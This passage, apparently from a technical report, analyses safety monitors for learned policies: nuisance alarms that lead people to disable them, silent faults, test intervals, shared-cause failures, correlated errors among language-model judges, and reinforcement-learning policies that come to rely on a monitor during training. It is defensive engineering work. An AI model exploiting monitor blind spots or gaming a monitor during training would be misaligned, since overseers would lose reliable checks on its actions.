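| Version | Guaranteed limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| No protective stop | – | 83 of 180 |
| Patient | 10% | 65 of 180 |
| Standard | 10% | 40 of 180 |
| Impatient | 27% | 19 of 180 |

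The best result therefore came with a much weaker guarantee against false alarms. The monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs, but the researchers used only ten starting positions per task. In some of the runs that the monitor failed to stop, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence. The stop also did not help the arm complete its task, which it did in 12 of the faulty runs without the stop and in 10 with the impatient version.

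The guarantee covers false alarms only within a single run, because the stake returns to 1 at the start of each run. With a 5% limit, 100 fault-free runs could produce five false alarms on average. If a false alarm in any run matters, Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the limit among the runs, although this makes the monitor less sensitive in each one.

### When false alarms lead people to switch checks off

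People who face too many false alarms may raise the threshold or switch the monitor off. In the Gaussian example, raising the threshold to reduce false alarms from 9% to 1% increases misses from 5% to 25%, and switching the monitor off increases them to 100%. Even if false alarms increase gradually, protection can drop abruptly when someone makes either change.

In October 2016, a Cessna operated by Hageland Aviation flew into a mountain near Togiak, Alaska. According to AVweb's *NTSB Cites Inadequate Training In Fatal Crash*, both pilots and their passenger died. The aircraft had a terrain warning system, but the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the crew had probably inhibited its alerts for most or all of the flight. The company's tolerance of this practice was a contributing factor, the agency found.

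In a presentation on the accident for the NTSB, Frantz (2018) explains that the alerts began when terrain ahead was within 700 feet of the aircraft's altitude, although the rules allowed daytime flights as low as 500 feet above the ground. Pilots on legal flights therefore received frequent nuisance alerts and routinely inhibited them. The alerts then stayed off until a pilot restored them, which the NTSB report identifies as a design limitation. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* describes the same habit at other Alaskan operators and mentions another crash, in Juneau, in which the warnings were inhibited.

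If the alerts had been on, they would have sounded almost continuously during the Togiak flight, so the crew might not have noticed when the danger became real. The accident shows how nuisance alerts can lead people to disable a monitor, but not how often this happens.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, checked the settings of 983 vehicles that owners had brought in for service. Its *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports that only 51% had their lane-keeping or lane-warning system switched on, compared with at least 90% for other crash-avoidance systems. Lane alerts often activate when there is no imminent danger. Drivers kept 54% of vibrating warnings on, but only 46% of audible ones.

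IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports a later survey of nearly 2,400 vehicles, in which the share with lane systems switched on had risen to 87%. Manufacturers had made the systems less annoying but also harder to switch off, and drivers had become more accepting of them, so the surveys cannot show how much each change contributed to the rise. The later survey also found audible speed warnings switched on in 14% of vehicles and visual ones in 71%. Neither survey measured how many false alarms each driver had received, so they do not show at what point drivers switch a system off.

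A monitor's value therefore depends on how many people keep it on. If a sensitive monitor prevents 90% of accidents when it is on, but only 51% of drivers use it, it prevents about 46% of accidents overall. One that prevents 80% and stays on in 87% of cars prevents about 70%.

### Signs of drift

A change in the number of alarms is the easiest sign to notice, and a fall can be more dangerous than a rise. When dirt lowers every score by 1 in the Gaussian example, false alarms drop from 9% to 1% while misses increase from 5% to 26%. This looks like an improvement to the operators. They should investigate an unexplained quiet period as well as a burst of alarms, and count alarms separately for conditions such as rain and darkness.

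The scores can reveal drift before an accident occurs. About half of new routine runs should score above the median of the routine calibration runs. If 70 of the next 100 do, this is very unlikely to be chance. Someone who repeats this comparison every day will eventually get a false signal, so an anytime-valid test is better for ongoing monitoring.

Operators should also look for faults that the monitor missed, for example by reviewing a sample of recorded runs that had no alarms. If the intended miss rate is 5%, one miss in 20 faults is normal, but four or more misses would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

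Another approach is to monitor the assumptions behind a safety guarantee directly. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues discuss an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline. Murky water can make its sonar less accurate than the designers assumed, and a strong current can change how it responds to commands. They propose estimating the probability that each relevant assumption still holds and combining these estimates. The relevant assumptions depend on the situation. For instance, once the vehicle has detected an obstacle, the assumption that it never overlooks one no longer matters for that obstacle.

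If a policy can retry rejected actions, a rising number of attempts per accepted action suggests that its proposals are getting worse or the check has become too strict. Operators should also record how often people override or inhibit the monitor and how long it stays off, because alarm counts also fall when the monitor is off.

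## Partly disabled monitors, silent faults and shared causes

A monitor can lose part of its protection without anyone switching it off. On the delivery vehicle, this could happen in five ways:

- A sensor dies, and the software treats the missing data as an empty road.
- The software skips one of its checks, such as the one for people behind the vehicle.
- An input freezes, so the monitor keeps judging a scene that has since changed.
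- Some of the policy's actions reach the motors by a route that bypasses the monitor.
- One of several monitors stops while the others carry on.

The harm depends on how many of the policy's dangerous errors occur in actions that bypass the monitor. Suppose the policy makes 1,000 dangerous errors and the monitor misses 1% of those it examines. If it examines every action, 10 errors get through. If 5% of actions bypass it and contain 5% of the errors, about 60 get through. If those actions contain half of the errors, 505 get through.

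Engineers know about some monitoring gaps because they created them, as when Uber disabled a test car's factory braking system before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A silent fault is more dangerous. A failed monitor and a working one both do nothing on an uneventful drive, so the fault stays hidden until someone tests the monitor or the policy makes a dangerous error.

*Monitor-Validity Failures* reproduces such a fault in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to language-model software. A detector correctly matched forbidden text, but the software never passed the result to the code that blocks outputs, so the text went through.

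*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent. A watchdog program stopped running, and nobody noticed for seven days. For months, 67 automated checks ran empty code and reported success. A backup failed for 60 days, and the cause was hard to find because the operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that were recorded as normal. People reading the agent's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. Wu studied a single system and included only incidents that its automated checks had not flagged, so the figures don't show how common such failures are.

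### How often to test a monitor

If a fault is detected immediately, the monitor is out of service only until someone repairs it, but a silent fault lasts until the next test or demand. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the resulting average unavailability, which is the share of time in which the monitor would not respond to a demand.

Suppose silent faults occur at a constant rate λ, and engineers test the monitor at intervals of τ. Each test reveals any fault, and the repair takes no time. At a time t after a test, the probability that the monitor is down is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This probability rises almost in a straight line from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next, so its average is

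unavailability ≈ λτ/2

The exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ). The table assumes one silent fault per 10,000 hours and one demand per 100 hours. The last column gives the average time between unprotected demands if nobody notices the fault until the next test.

| Test interval | Unavailability, approximate | Unavailability, exact | Time between unprotected demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.05% | 0.05% | 200,000 hours |
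| 100 hours | 0.5% | 0.5% | 20,000 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 5% | 4.8% | 2,100 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 50% | 37% | 270 hours |

Average harm therefore rises gradually as tests become less frequent, even though each vehicle loses its protection all at once. At 5% unavailability, about one vehicle in 20 is driving with no working monitor.

With tests every 1,000 hours, a fault lasts 500 hours on average, and about five demands occur in that time. If the first demand causes an accident, someone will probably find and repair the fault before the other four occur. But for about 90% of faults, at least one demand occurs before the next test. The vehicle would then have such an accident about every 11,000 hours, compared with about every 10,000 hours without tests. With tests every 10 hours, a demand occurs before the next test for only about 5% of faults, and the vehicle would have an accident about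 every 200,000 hours. To prevent accidents, tests have to be much more frequent than demands. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend average unavailability as a measure for safety systems that face less than one demand a year, for which annual tests can be frequent enough.

The fault rate λ is hard to estimate from incident reports. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that runs language models, argues that silent failures are under-represented in these reports because most systems cannot detect them. Test results are a better source, but they accumulate slowly. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a component develops two silent faults per million hours and engineers test it once a year. On average, they run about 56 tests before one finds a fault. With 25 such components, they would find one about every two years on average.

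Few tests reveal every fault. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, divide the fault rate into one rate for faults that the test reveals and another for faults that it misses. The missed faults accumulate until a more thorough overhaul. Suppose a quick test every 10 hours reveals 90% of faults, and an overhaul every 10,000 hours reveals the rest. The faults that the quick test reveals contribute 0.045% to the monitor's unavailability, and those it misses contribute about 5%. The monitor is then about as unreliable as one that gets a complete test every 1,000 hours, and running the quick test more often would hardly help.

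### Two monitors that fail together

A second monitor can cover for the first if either one can trigger the fallback. If each is down 1% of the time and their faults are independent, the simplest estimate is that both are down 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time.

Even with independent faults, this figure is slightly too low when engineers test both monitors at the same time, because both are then most likely to be down at the same moment, just before a test. Averaging the product of their probabilities of being down over the interval between tests gives (λτ)²/3, or about 0.013%. Testing one monitor halfway between the tests of the other reduces this to about 0.008%.

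Shared causes matter far more. Redundant parts may depend on the same software, communication link, calibration or power supply, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out. The beta-factor model assumes that a fraction β of each monitor's faults disables all the monitors at once, while the rest strike independently. If each monitor has an unavailability of q, then two monitors are down together for a share of time of about

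βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 1% and β = 10%, this is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%, which is 11 times the estimate that assumes independent failures. The table extends the calculation to three monitors and ignores the effect of test timing.

| Number of monitors | No shared faults | 1% of faults shared | 10% of faults shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.020% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.010% | 0.100% |

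When 10% of faults are shared, adding a third monitor reduces unavailability only from 0.108% to 0.100%. Reducing shared faults from 10% to 1% lowers it to 0.020% with only two monitors. An engineer with a limited budget should therefore usually remove shared causes before adding a third monitor.

Two monitors also produce up to twice as many false alarms as one. A common compromise is to install three and start the fallback only when two agree. The system then loses its protection whenever any two are down. Independent faults are therefore about three times as likely to disable it as to disable a pair in which either monitor can act. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example of this arrangement, with β = 10%, shared faults account for about 87% of the unavailability.

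β is usually uncertain, and the model treats every shared fault as a simultaneous loss of all monitors. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish sudden shocks from stresses such as heat, humidity or vibration, which can disable components one after another. After a power surge, both monitors may be dead before anyone can react. If heat is slowly damaging both, finding the first fault gives engineers a chance to replace the second monitor in time.

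They have this chance only if they test each monitor separately. If one of the two has failed silently, the other still raises the alarm, so a test of the pair as a whole succeeds even though the pair's unavailability has risen from 0.11% to 1%.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Monitors can also make the same errors of judgement while all of them are running. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer for each of the 1,000 pairs.

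All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli converts the average correlation r between the models' errors into a number of effectively independent votes:

n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 9 models and r = 0.391, n_eff is 2.18. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/r, or about 2.6, so adding more models with the same correlation would never provide the equivalent of three independent votes.

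These language tasks included many pairs on which people disagree, so the correlation among models that check an agent's actions could be quite different. The choice of models also seems to matter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. Choosing the most accurate models can therefore make their errors more correlated. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for differences in how they produce their outputs agreed on the same wrong answer less often than other equally capable groups.

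### A complex channel and a simple one

Separate development teams do not guarantee independent failures, because some situations are difficult for everyone. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this problem for one kind of two-system design. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

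Littlewood and Rushby call such a simple channel "possibly perfect". A perfect channel never suffers a critical failure, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. Then

probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ p_A × p_B

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Under the cautious assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, the system fails exactly when A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it does not affect whether A fails on a given demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, which would be wrong for the failure rates of two imperfect channels.

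In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. For instance, if A fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also cast doubt on B. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a common fault defeats both channels:

probability of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

Here P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates, assuming no common fault. With the values they consider plausible and cautious, C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving the channels would soon stop reducing the total much, because C would remain. If P_A and P_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵.

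For a monitor that watches a working system, the corresponding bound on the rate of undetected dangerous failures is M + F × P_B. M is the rate of failures from mechanisms that the two systems share, such as sensors, and F is the rate at which the working system fails dangerously. Suppose the delivery vehicle's policy errs dangerously once per 100 hours and P_B is 0.1%. Without shared mechanisms, the bound is one undetected failure per 100,000 hours. This figure averages over two possibilities. The monitor is probably perfect, but if it isn't, every vehicle with the same design has the same fault.

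The analysis leaves out random hardware faults. If silent ones make this monitor unavailable 5% of the time, they leave one demand unprotected every 2,000 hours, which is 50 times the rate from possible design faults. A mathematically verified monitor therefore still needs regular tests.

The simple channel must also be simple enough to make a claim of perfection believable. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* calls this unlikely for a learned model, because failures are too easy to find. The argument can cover a learned policy under a small rule-based monitor, but not one under a learned monitor. If both are learned, engineers have to measure how often both fail on the same demand.

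A working monitor has no effect if the rest of the system doesn't act on its output, as in the NeMo Guardrails case. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The plane had two computers for controlling the fuel pumps and used the one judged healthier. That computer generated correct commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them. A separate component monitored the fuel level and could generate a warning, but the warning computer disregarded it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers chose this rule to avoid false alarms.

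### Heartbeats, test inputs and comparisons

A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals while it runs, so that a separate program can raise the alarm when the signal stops. Wu's watchdog now updates a heartbeat file, and an independent job can check the file's age. A heartbeat reveals a crashed or stuck program quickly, so these faults add almost nothing to the monitor's unavailability. But it would not have revealed the 67 empty checks, which ran on schedule. It also misses a frozen camera unless it includes the age of the latest image, and even that fails if the camera puts new timestamps on old images.

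Known test inputs can reveal faults in a monitor that is still running. *Monitor-Validity Failures* places a harmless marker, such as the name of a forbidden tool, only in the part of the data under test, then checks whether the monitor detects the marker and whether the software blocks the action. In five cases the paper examined closely, ordinary functional tests passed despite the fault. In two of them, including the NeMo Guardrails case, a test that checked only for detection would also have missed the fault. Wu's 67 empty checks were found in a similar way, when a deliberate violation failed to set off an alarm.

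A test input checks only the components it passes through. If engineers feed a stored image of a pedestrian into the delivery vehicle's software, the test bypasses the lens and cannot reveal dirt on it. A dummy in front of the camera tests the lens as well, but an obvious dummy may still trigger a monitor that has become too insensitive to detect a real person at dusk. A complete test also has to operate the brakes, so it is best done before the vehicle leaves the depot, but it then cannot reveal a fault that develops an hour later.

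Engineers can check two monitors continuously, without staging a danger, by comparing their distance measurements. A frozen sensor soon disagrees with a working one when the vehicle moves. Comparing alarms is less informative, because on an empty road a failed monitor and a healthy one both report no alarm. With only two monitors, a disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. Agreement can also be misleading. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that consistent shared errors leave no contradiction to detect. Kohli's nine models agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on about 29 of them.

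A monitor can detect a broken sensor without a second one by checking whether its readings are physically plausible, but this check can also reject true data. In May 1997, an Airbus A300 went into a series of stalls and rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a monitor treated such readings as evidence of a faulty data connection and reset it. The instrument displays went blank for a while as the pilots tried to recover.

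Separate sensors and power supplies reduce the share of faults that disable both monitors. The remaining faults are more likely to make the monitors disagree, which makes comparing them more useful, but separation doesn't reveal faults without that comparison. It also doesn't help if both monitors follow the same mistaken requirement or if their alarms depend on the same channel. In one of Wu's incidents, the gateway that carried the agent's messages was down for nine hours, and three independent alarms failed. One failed because a night-time filter suppressed both notification channels, including the one for emergencies. Wu has since required alerts about a failed component to travel by a route that the component cannot take down.

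## Learned policies that come to depend on their monitor

A monitor can affect how often a policy errs if the policy was trained with the monitor running, even if the monitor has its own sensors, power supply and alarm route. Most of the policies in this section were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. A monitor that corrects dangerous actions during training also prevents their bad consequences, so the policy may never learn to avoid those actions.

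Suppose the delivery vehicle trains in a simulator that gives 1 point for each second saved and deducts 1,000 points for a collision. When a pedestrian steps out, driving on until the monitor brakes saves one second over braking early. Driving on would cause a collision and lose 1,000 points without a monitor, but with one it earns an extra point, so the policy learns to drive on. The vehicle is safe and slightly faster until the monitor fails. Deducting 2 points each time the monitor intervenes would make braking early score higher.

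In this example, the monitor overwrites the policy's action, so the policy gets credit for an unsafe proposal. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues can instead remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses, so it gets no credit for proposing them but also learns nothing about them.

### Testing 880 policies with the monitor on and off

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 policies in simulation to test whether policies come to depend on their monitor. They combined three tasks, two learning algorithms, four monitor designs and five training schemes into 88 configurations, and trained ten policies per configuration with different random seeds. They then ran each trained policy 100 times with the monitor on and 100 times with it off.

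In the two docking tasks, one in two dimensions and the other in three, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from another and has to come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The monitor enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m. It either switches to a backup controller or works as a safety filter. To decide when to intervene, it either uses a safe set that the designers defined in advance or simulates what the backup controller could still achieve.

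The table gives the share of successful dockings for policies trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's actions.

| Task | Monitor design | Penalty for interventions | Success, monitor on | Success, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | Backup, simulated | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D | Backup, simulated | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D | Backup, simulated | No | 50% | 44% |
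| 3D | Backup, simulated | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D | Filter, simulated | No | 96% | 19% |
| 2D | Filter, simulated | Yes | 95% | 77% |
| 2D | Filter, safe set | No | 96% | 23% |
| 2D | Filter, safe set | Yes | 93% | 80% |
| 2D | Backup, safe set | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D | Backup, safe set | Yes | 88% | 89% |

Policies trained with a filter that corrected them without a penalty were the least able to dock without the filter. In all three of these two-dimensional designs where this loss of ability was large, penalties reduced it but did not always eliminate it. Some seeds in a group produced dependent policies and others did not, which the averages do not show. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a monitor always carries a risk of dependence but only sometimes causes it.

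A policy trained without a monitor can also depend on one. In the experiment behind the first row, policies trained with neither a monitor nor a penalty for speeding docked in 27% of runs with the monitor off and 73% with it on. Policies trained with the penalty but no monitor docked in 93% of runs with the monitor off. The missing penalty therefore probably explains much of the fall from 92% to 34%. The omission is easy to overlook while the monitor is on, because a policy that never learned the speed limit still scores 92% when the monitor enforces it.

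The penalties also differed in size. An unmonitored policy lost at least 0.1 points for each step above the speed limit, while a monitored one lost only 0.001 points for each step with an intervention. In the second row of the table, the policies triggered about 108 interventions per run and so lost about 0.11 points, compared with the 1 point they earned for a successful docking. A larger penalty might have prevented more of the dependence, but Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size to future work.

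A policy can also dock successfully while behaving unsafely. In the last two rows, the penalty hardly changes the success rate. With the monitor off, however, policies trained without a penalty broke a speed limit in 155 of 230 steps on average, compared with about 1 of 703 for those trained with one. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained without a shield similarly earned a reasonable reward while continuing to break the safety rule.

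In the third task, the policy has to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright for 200 steps. PPO policies that had trained with the monitor did this in every run with the monitor off, with or without a penalty, except when training recorded the monitor's action as if the policy had chosen it. Policies trained that way needed about 28 interventions per run, and without the monitor the pendulum left the permitted range after 65 steps on average. Recording actions this way caused no such failures with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that can also learn from stored actions of earlier policies. The likely reason, given in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), is that algorithms like PPO have to learn from the action the policy proposed, not from the monitor's replacement.

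Hamilton and colleagues found dependence more often with PPO than with SAC. The docking results provide little evidence about this difference, because the SAC policies rarely docked even with the monitor on, and the task designers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind.

Even with ten seeds, chance can affect the results considerably. Four of the two-dimensional experiments included policies trained in nominally the same way, without a monitor and with a penalty for speeding, but their success rates when tested without a monitor ranged from 68% to 93%. Comparisons between rows of the table are therefore less reliable than comparisons within a row, which use the same policies. All the tests ran in simulation with perfect knowledge of the state, so they did not measure the effect of sensor noise.

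### Removing a shield after training

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Their shield calculates the risk of a collision over the next few moves and blocks actions that are too risky. In one experiment, the rewards encouraged the policy to win by cutting off the other snake, which requires getting dangerously close. With some shields, the policy also lost 100 points for each blocked action, the same penalty as for losing a game. The table shows wins in 1,000 games.

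| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, with penalty | 741 | 925 |

All four policies perform almost equally well with the shield on, so a test of the complete system would not reveal the difference. With the shield off, the policy trained without it wins most often and causes the fewest collisions. Penalties narrow the gap but don't close it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the actual danger harder to learn because it applies to actions that might lead to a collision several moves later. The table compares single trained policies, so chance during training may account for part of the gap, although a more cautious type of player showed a similar pattern on another map.

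Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) report in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that policies can remain safe after a shield is removed. They used six small grid worlds, such as a maze with traps, in which the policy has only partial information about its surroundings. They trained policies with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then either removed it at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. Training continued in both cases.

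After training, policies that had never had a shield broke the safety rule in 1,023 of 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six worlds. Policies that had lost the shield suddenly broke it in 502 episodes, and those that had lost it gradually broke it in 5. The claim that policies remain safe nearly holds for gradual removal, but not for sudden removal. Gradual removal was also safer during training, with 27 violations compared with 1,867.

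Unlike the policies in the other two studies, those trained by Carr and colleagues could keep learning without full protection. Hamilton and colleagues and Könighofer and colleagues switched the monitor off only after training or during pauses for evaluation, so their policies could not adapt. Continued learning cannot fully explain why policies did well after gradual removal, because those that lost their shield suddenly also kept learning. Gradual removal lets a policy encounter a few of the dangers while the shield still prevents most of them, but Carr and colleagues do not isolate why this works so much better than sudden removal.

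The difference may come from the tasks. It does not come from how the shield intervenes, because the shields in Snake and in the grid worlds both block actions before the policy chooses. A policy in a small grid world can learn a route that stays away from every trap, but a snake that wins by cutting off its opponent has to take risks, and a docking spacecraft has to obey its speed limit at every step. A designer therefore cannot assume that gradual removal would work as well in Snake or spacecraft docking as in the grid worlds.

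### The case for relying on the filter

Some researchers deliberately train policies to rely on a filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a filter leads to the best possible safe policy if the filter prevents every violation, restricts the policy as little as possible and stays in place after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and operation, because the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. The robot policies in *FAITH* (2026) also adapt to a filter during training, and their task reward contains no safety term.

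*Safety Filtering While Training* acknowledges that a policy may come to depend on the filter but does not consider this a problem if the filter stays on. The Snake results support this view as long as the shield works. In an experiment with a simpler learning method, Könighofer and colleagues found that, with the shield on, a policy trained with it won 96 of 100 games, while one trained without it won 54.

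The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the filter can fail. A filter that becomes noisy or slow in service is no longer the one the policy trained with, so the optimality proof no longer applies. If the machine can stop safely as soon as its filter fails, depending on the filter may be acceptable in exchange for better performance. Dependence is much more dangerous if the filter can degrade unnoticed.

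To make a policy safe even without its filter, designers can train it to reproduce the filter's decisions. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), policies learn to match the filter's outputs in artificial near-collision situations, which they might rarely encounter in ordinary training. The researchers then tested each policy in 100 episodes without the filter. Among the policies that controlled acceleration, only the two variants trained without the matching step collided in the training scenes.

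### When a better driver makes the monitor less effective

A policy can also make a monitor less useful without ever training with it. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in the CARLA driving simulator with five versions of a learned controller, saved at successive stages of its training. The monitor, which did not change, used lidar to detect obstacles and braked if the car came too close.

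Each controller drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The researchers ran the car without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same drive and allowed the monitor to brake during the last two seconds before the crash. This showed which of the controller's crashes the monitor could prevent. The table compares the second controller with the fifth, which had trained for longer.

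| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The fifth controller drives better on its own at every level of traffic, but the car is less safe with it when the monitor is on. With twice the vehicles, the controller alone crashes 26% less often, but the share of crashes that the monitor fails to prevent rises from 25% to 40%. With the monitor on, the car therefore crashes about 18% more often (0.74 × 40/25 ≈ 1.18). The additional training had mostly eliminated the kinds of crash that the monitor could prevent.

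If an engineer measured the monitor with the second controller and assumed it would work equally well with the fifth, they would expect 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over the four levels of traffic. The actual figure is 0.174. This is the problem of measuring a monitor on the wrong demands, caused here by an update to the policy.

Not every update had this effect. The second controller was better than the first both with and without the monitor, and the car with the fifth controller was still safer than the car with the first. The simulated car was far more dangerous than any real product, and the monitor's false alarms could not cause accidents in the test. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that such reversals can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do.

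### What tests with the monitor on or off leave open

Nearly all these tests compare a working monitor with no monitor. If harm never falls as a monitor fault gets worse, the harm with a partly disabled monitor lies between the two results, but that range can be very wide. In the first row of the docking table, success with a partly disabled monitor could be anywhere between 92% and 34%, and it could fall gradually or abruptly as the fault gets worse.

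The number of interventions roughly indicates how sensitive a policy is to a partial monitor fault. In two-dimensional docking, the monitor that switches to a backup at the edge of a predefined safe set intervened about 242 times per run for the policy trained without a penalty and about once per run for the policy trained with a penalty. If the monitor missed 1% of the interventions it should make, it would miss about 2.4 per run with the first policy and about 0.01 with the second. The effect on safety would also depend on how many misses occur in a row.

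If a monitor can make performance worse, tests with it on and off do not set limits on how the system will perform when the monitor is partly disabled. In three-dimensional docking, the filter that simulates the backup controller intervened at every step. Policies trained without a monitor but with a penalty for speeding docked in 80% of runs on their own and in 3% with this filter. Partly disabling the filter might therefore increase the success rate.

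Carr and colleagues removed the shield gradually, so their policy trained with a monitor that worked only some of the time. They measured how well the policy coped once the shield was gone. They did not test how a finished policy behaves when its shield works 90% or 50% of the time, and neither did Hamilton, Könighofer, Terrosi or their colleagues.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) comes closer to providing a degradation curve, but the researchers added a filter to existing robot policies. With an exact simulator, the filter increased the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across eight combinations of policy and benchmark. The researchers also measured how this gain changed as they added random errors to the object positions the filter received. Repeating such a test on policies trained with and without the filter would show whether dependence makes the curve steeper.

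### Penalties, logs and joint retests

The most direct way to reduce dependence is to penalise the policy during training each time the monitor intervenes. The penalty has to outweigh whatever the policy gains by letting the monitor act, but a very large one can make learning harder. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) deducted 100 points for each intervention while training policies to balance simulated machines with as few control updates as possible. Several learning algorithms produced policies that rarely or never triggered the monitor, but PPO did not. On a pendulum, its policies either updated the controls as often as possible or triggered the monitor repeatedly.

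A low intervention rate holds only for the conditions tested. One of these policies, which balanced a pole on a moving cart, triggered the monitor in 0.04% of its decisions under normal conditions. When the researchers made the simulated machine 30% lighter, the rate rose to about 14%. Every run still ended safely, but only with the monitor's help, so engineers should also measure how much a policy depends on its monitor under unusual loads and disturbances.

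Penalties can also make the monitor look worse. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 dangerous errors and the monitor catches 990. If training with a penalty eliminates 90% of the errors that the monitor can detect, 99 of these remain, along with the 10 that it misses. The monitor now catches only 91% of errors instead of 99%, but the system is no less safe while the monitor is running, and it would be far safer than before if the monitor were removed. With the monitor running, the system becomes more dangerous only if the number of undetected errors rises, for example because the policy replaces detectable errors with undetectable ones. Terrosi and colleagues asked whether using a monitor's alerts in training would make this kind of problem worse, but they did not test it.

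To see how much a policy depends on its monitor in service, engineers need to record both the action the policy proposed and the action the machine carried out. If the delivery vehicle stops safely for 100 pedestrians, a log of executed actions shows 100 correct stops, but a log of proposals might show that the policy would have driven on in 30 of those cases. Engineers can then replay those 30 cases in a simulator without the monitor to find out which would have ended in a collision and which interventions were unnecessary. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of robots that learn from their own experience, that frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe policy. If the records leave out interventions, a success that depended on the monitor can look like evidence that the policy is safe without it.

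Terrosi and colleagues conclude that every change to a learned controller requires a new quantitative assessment of the controller and monitor together. Zhou and colleagues extend this to changes in the monitor or backup controller, and recommend checking detection errors, response delays and the ability to recover as a whole. Engineers can measure a degradation curve for the old and new controllers in the same simulated scenarios. If crashes without the monitor increase from one version to the next while crashes with it stay constant, the new policy depends more on the monitor, even though the vehicle's normal safety record has not changed.

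## Deciding what happens when no verdict arrives

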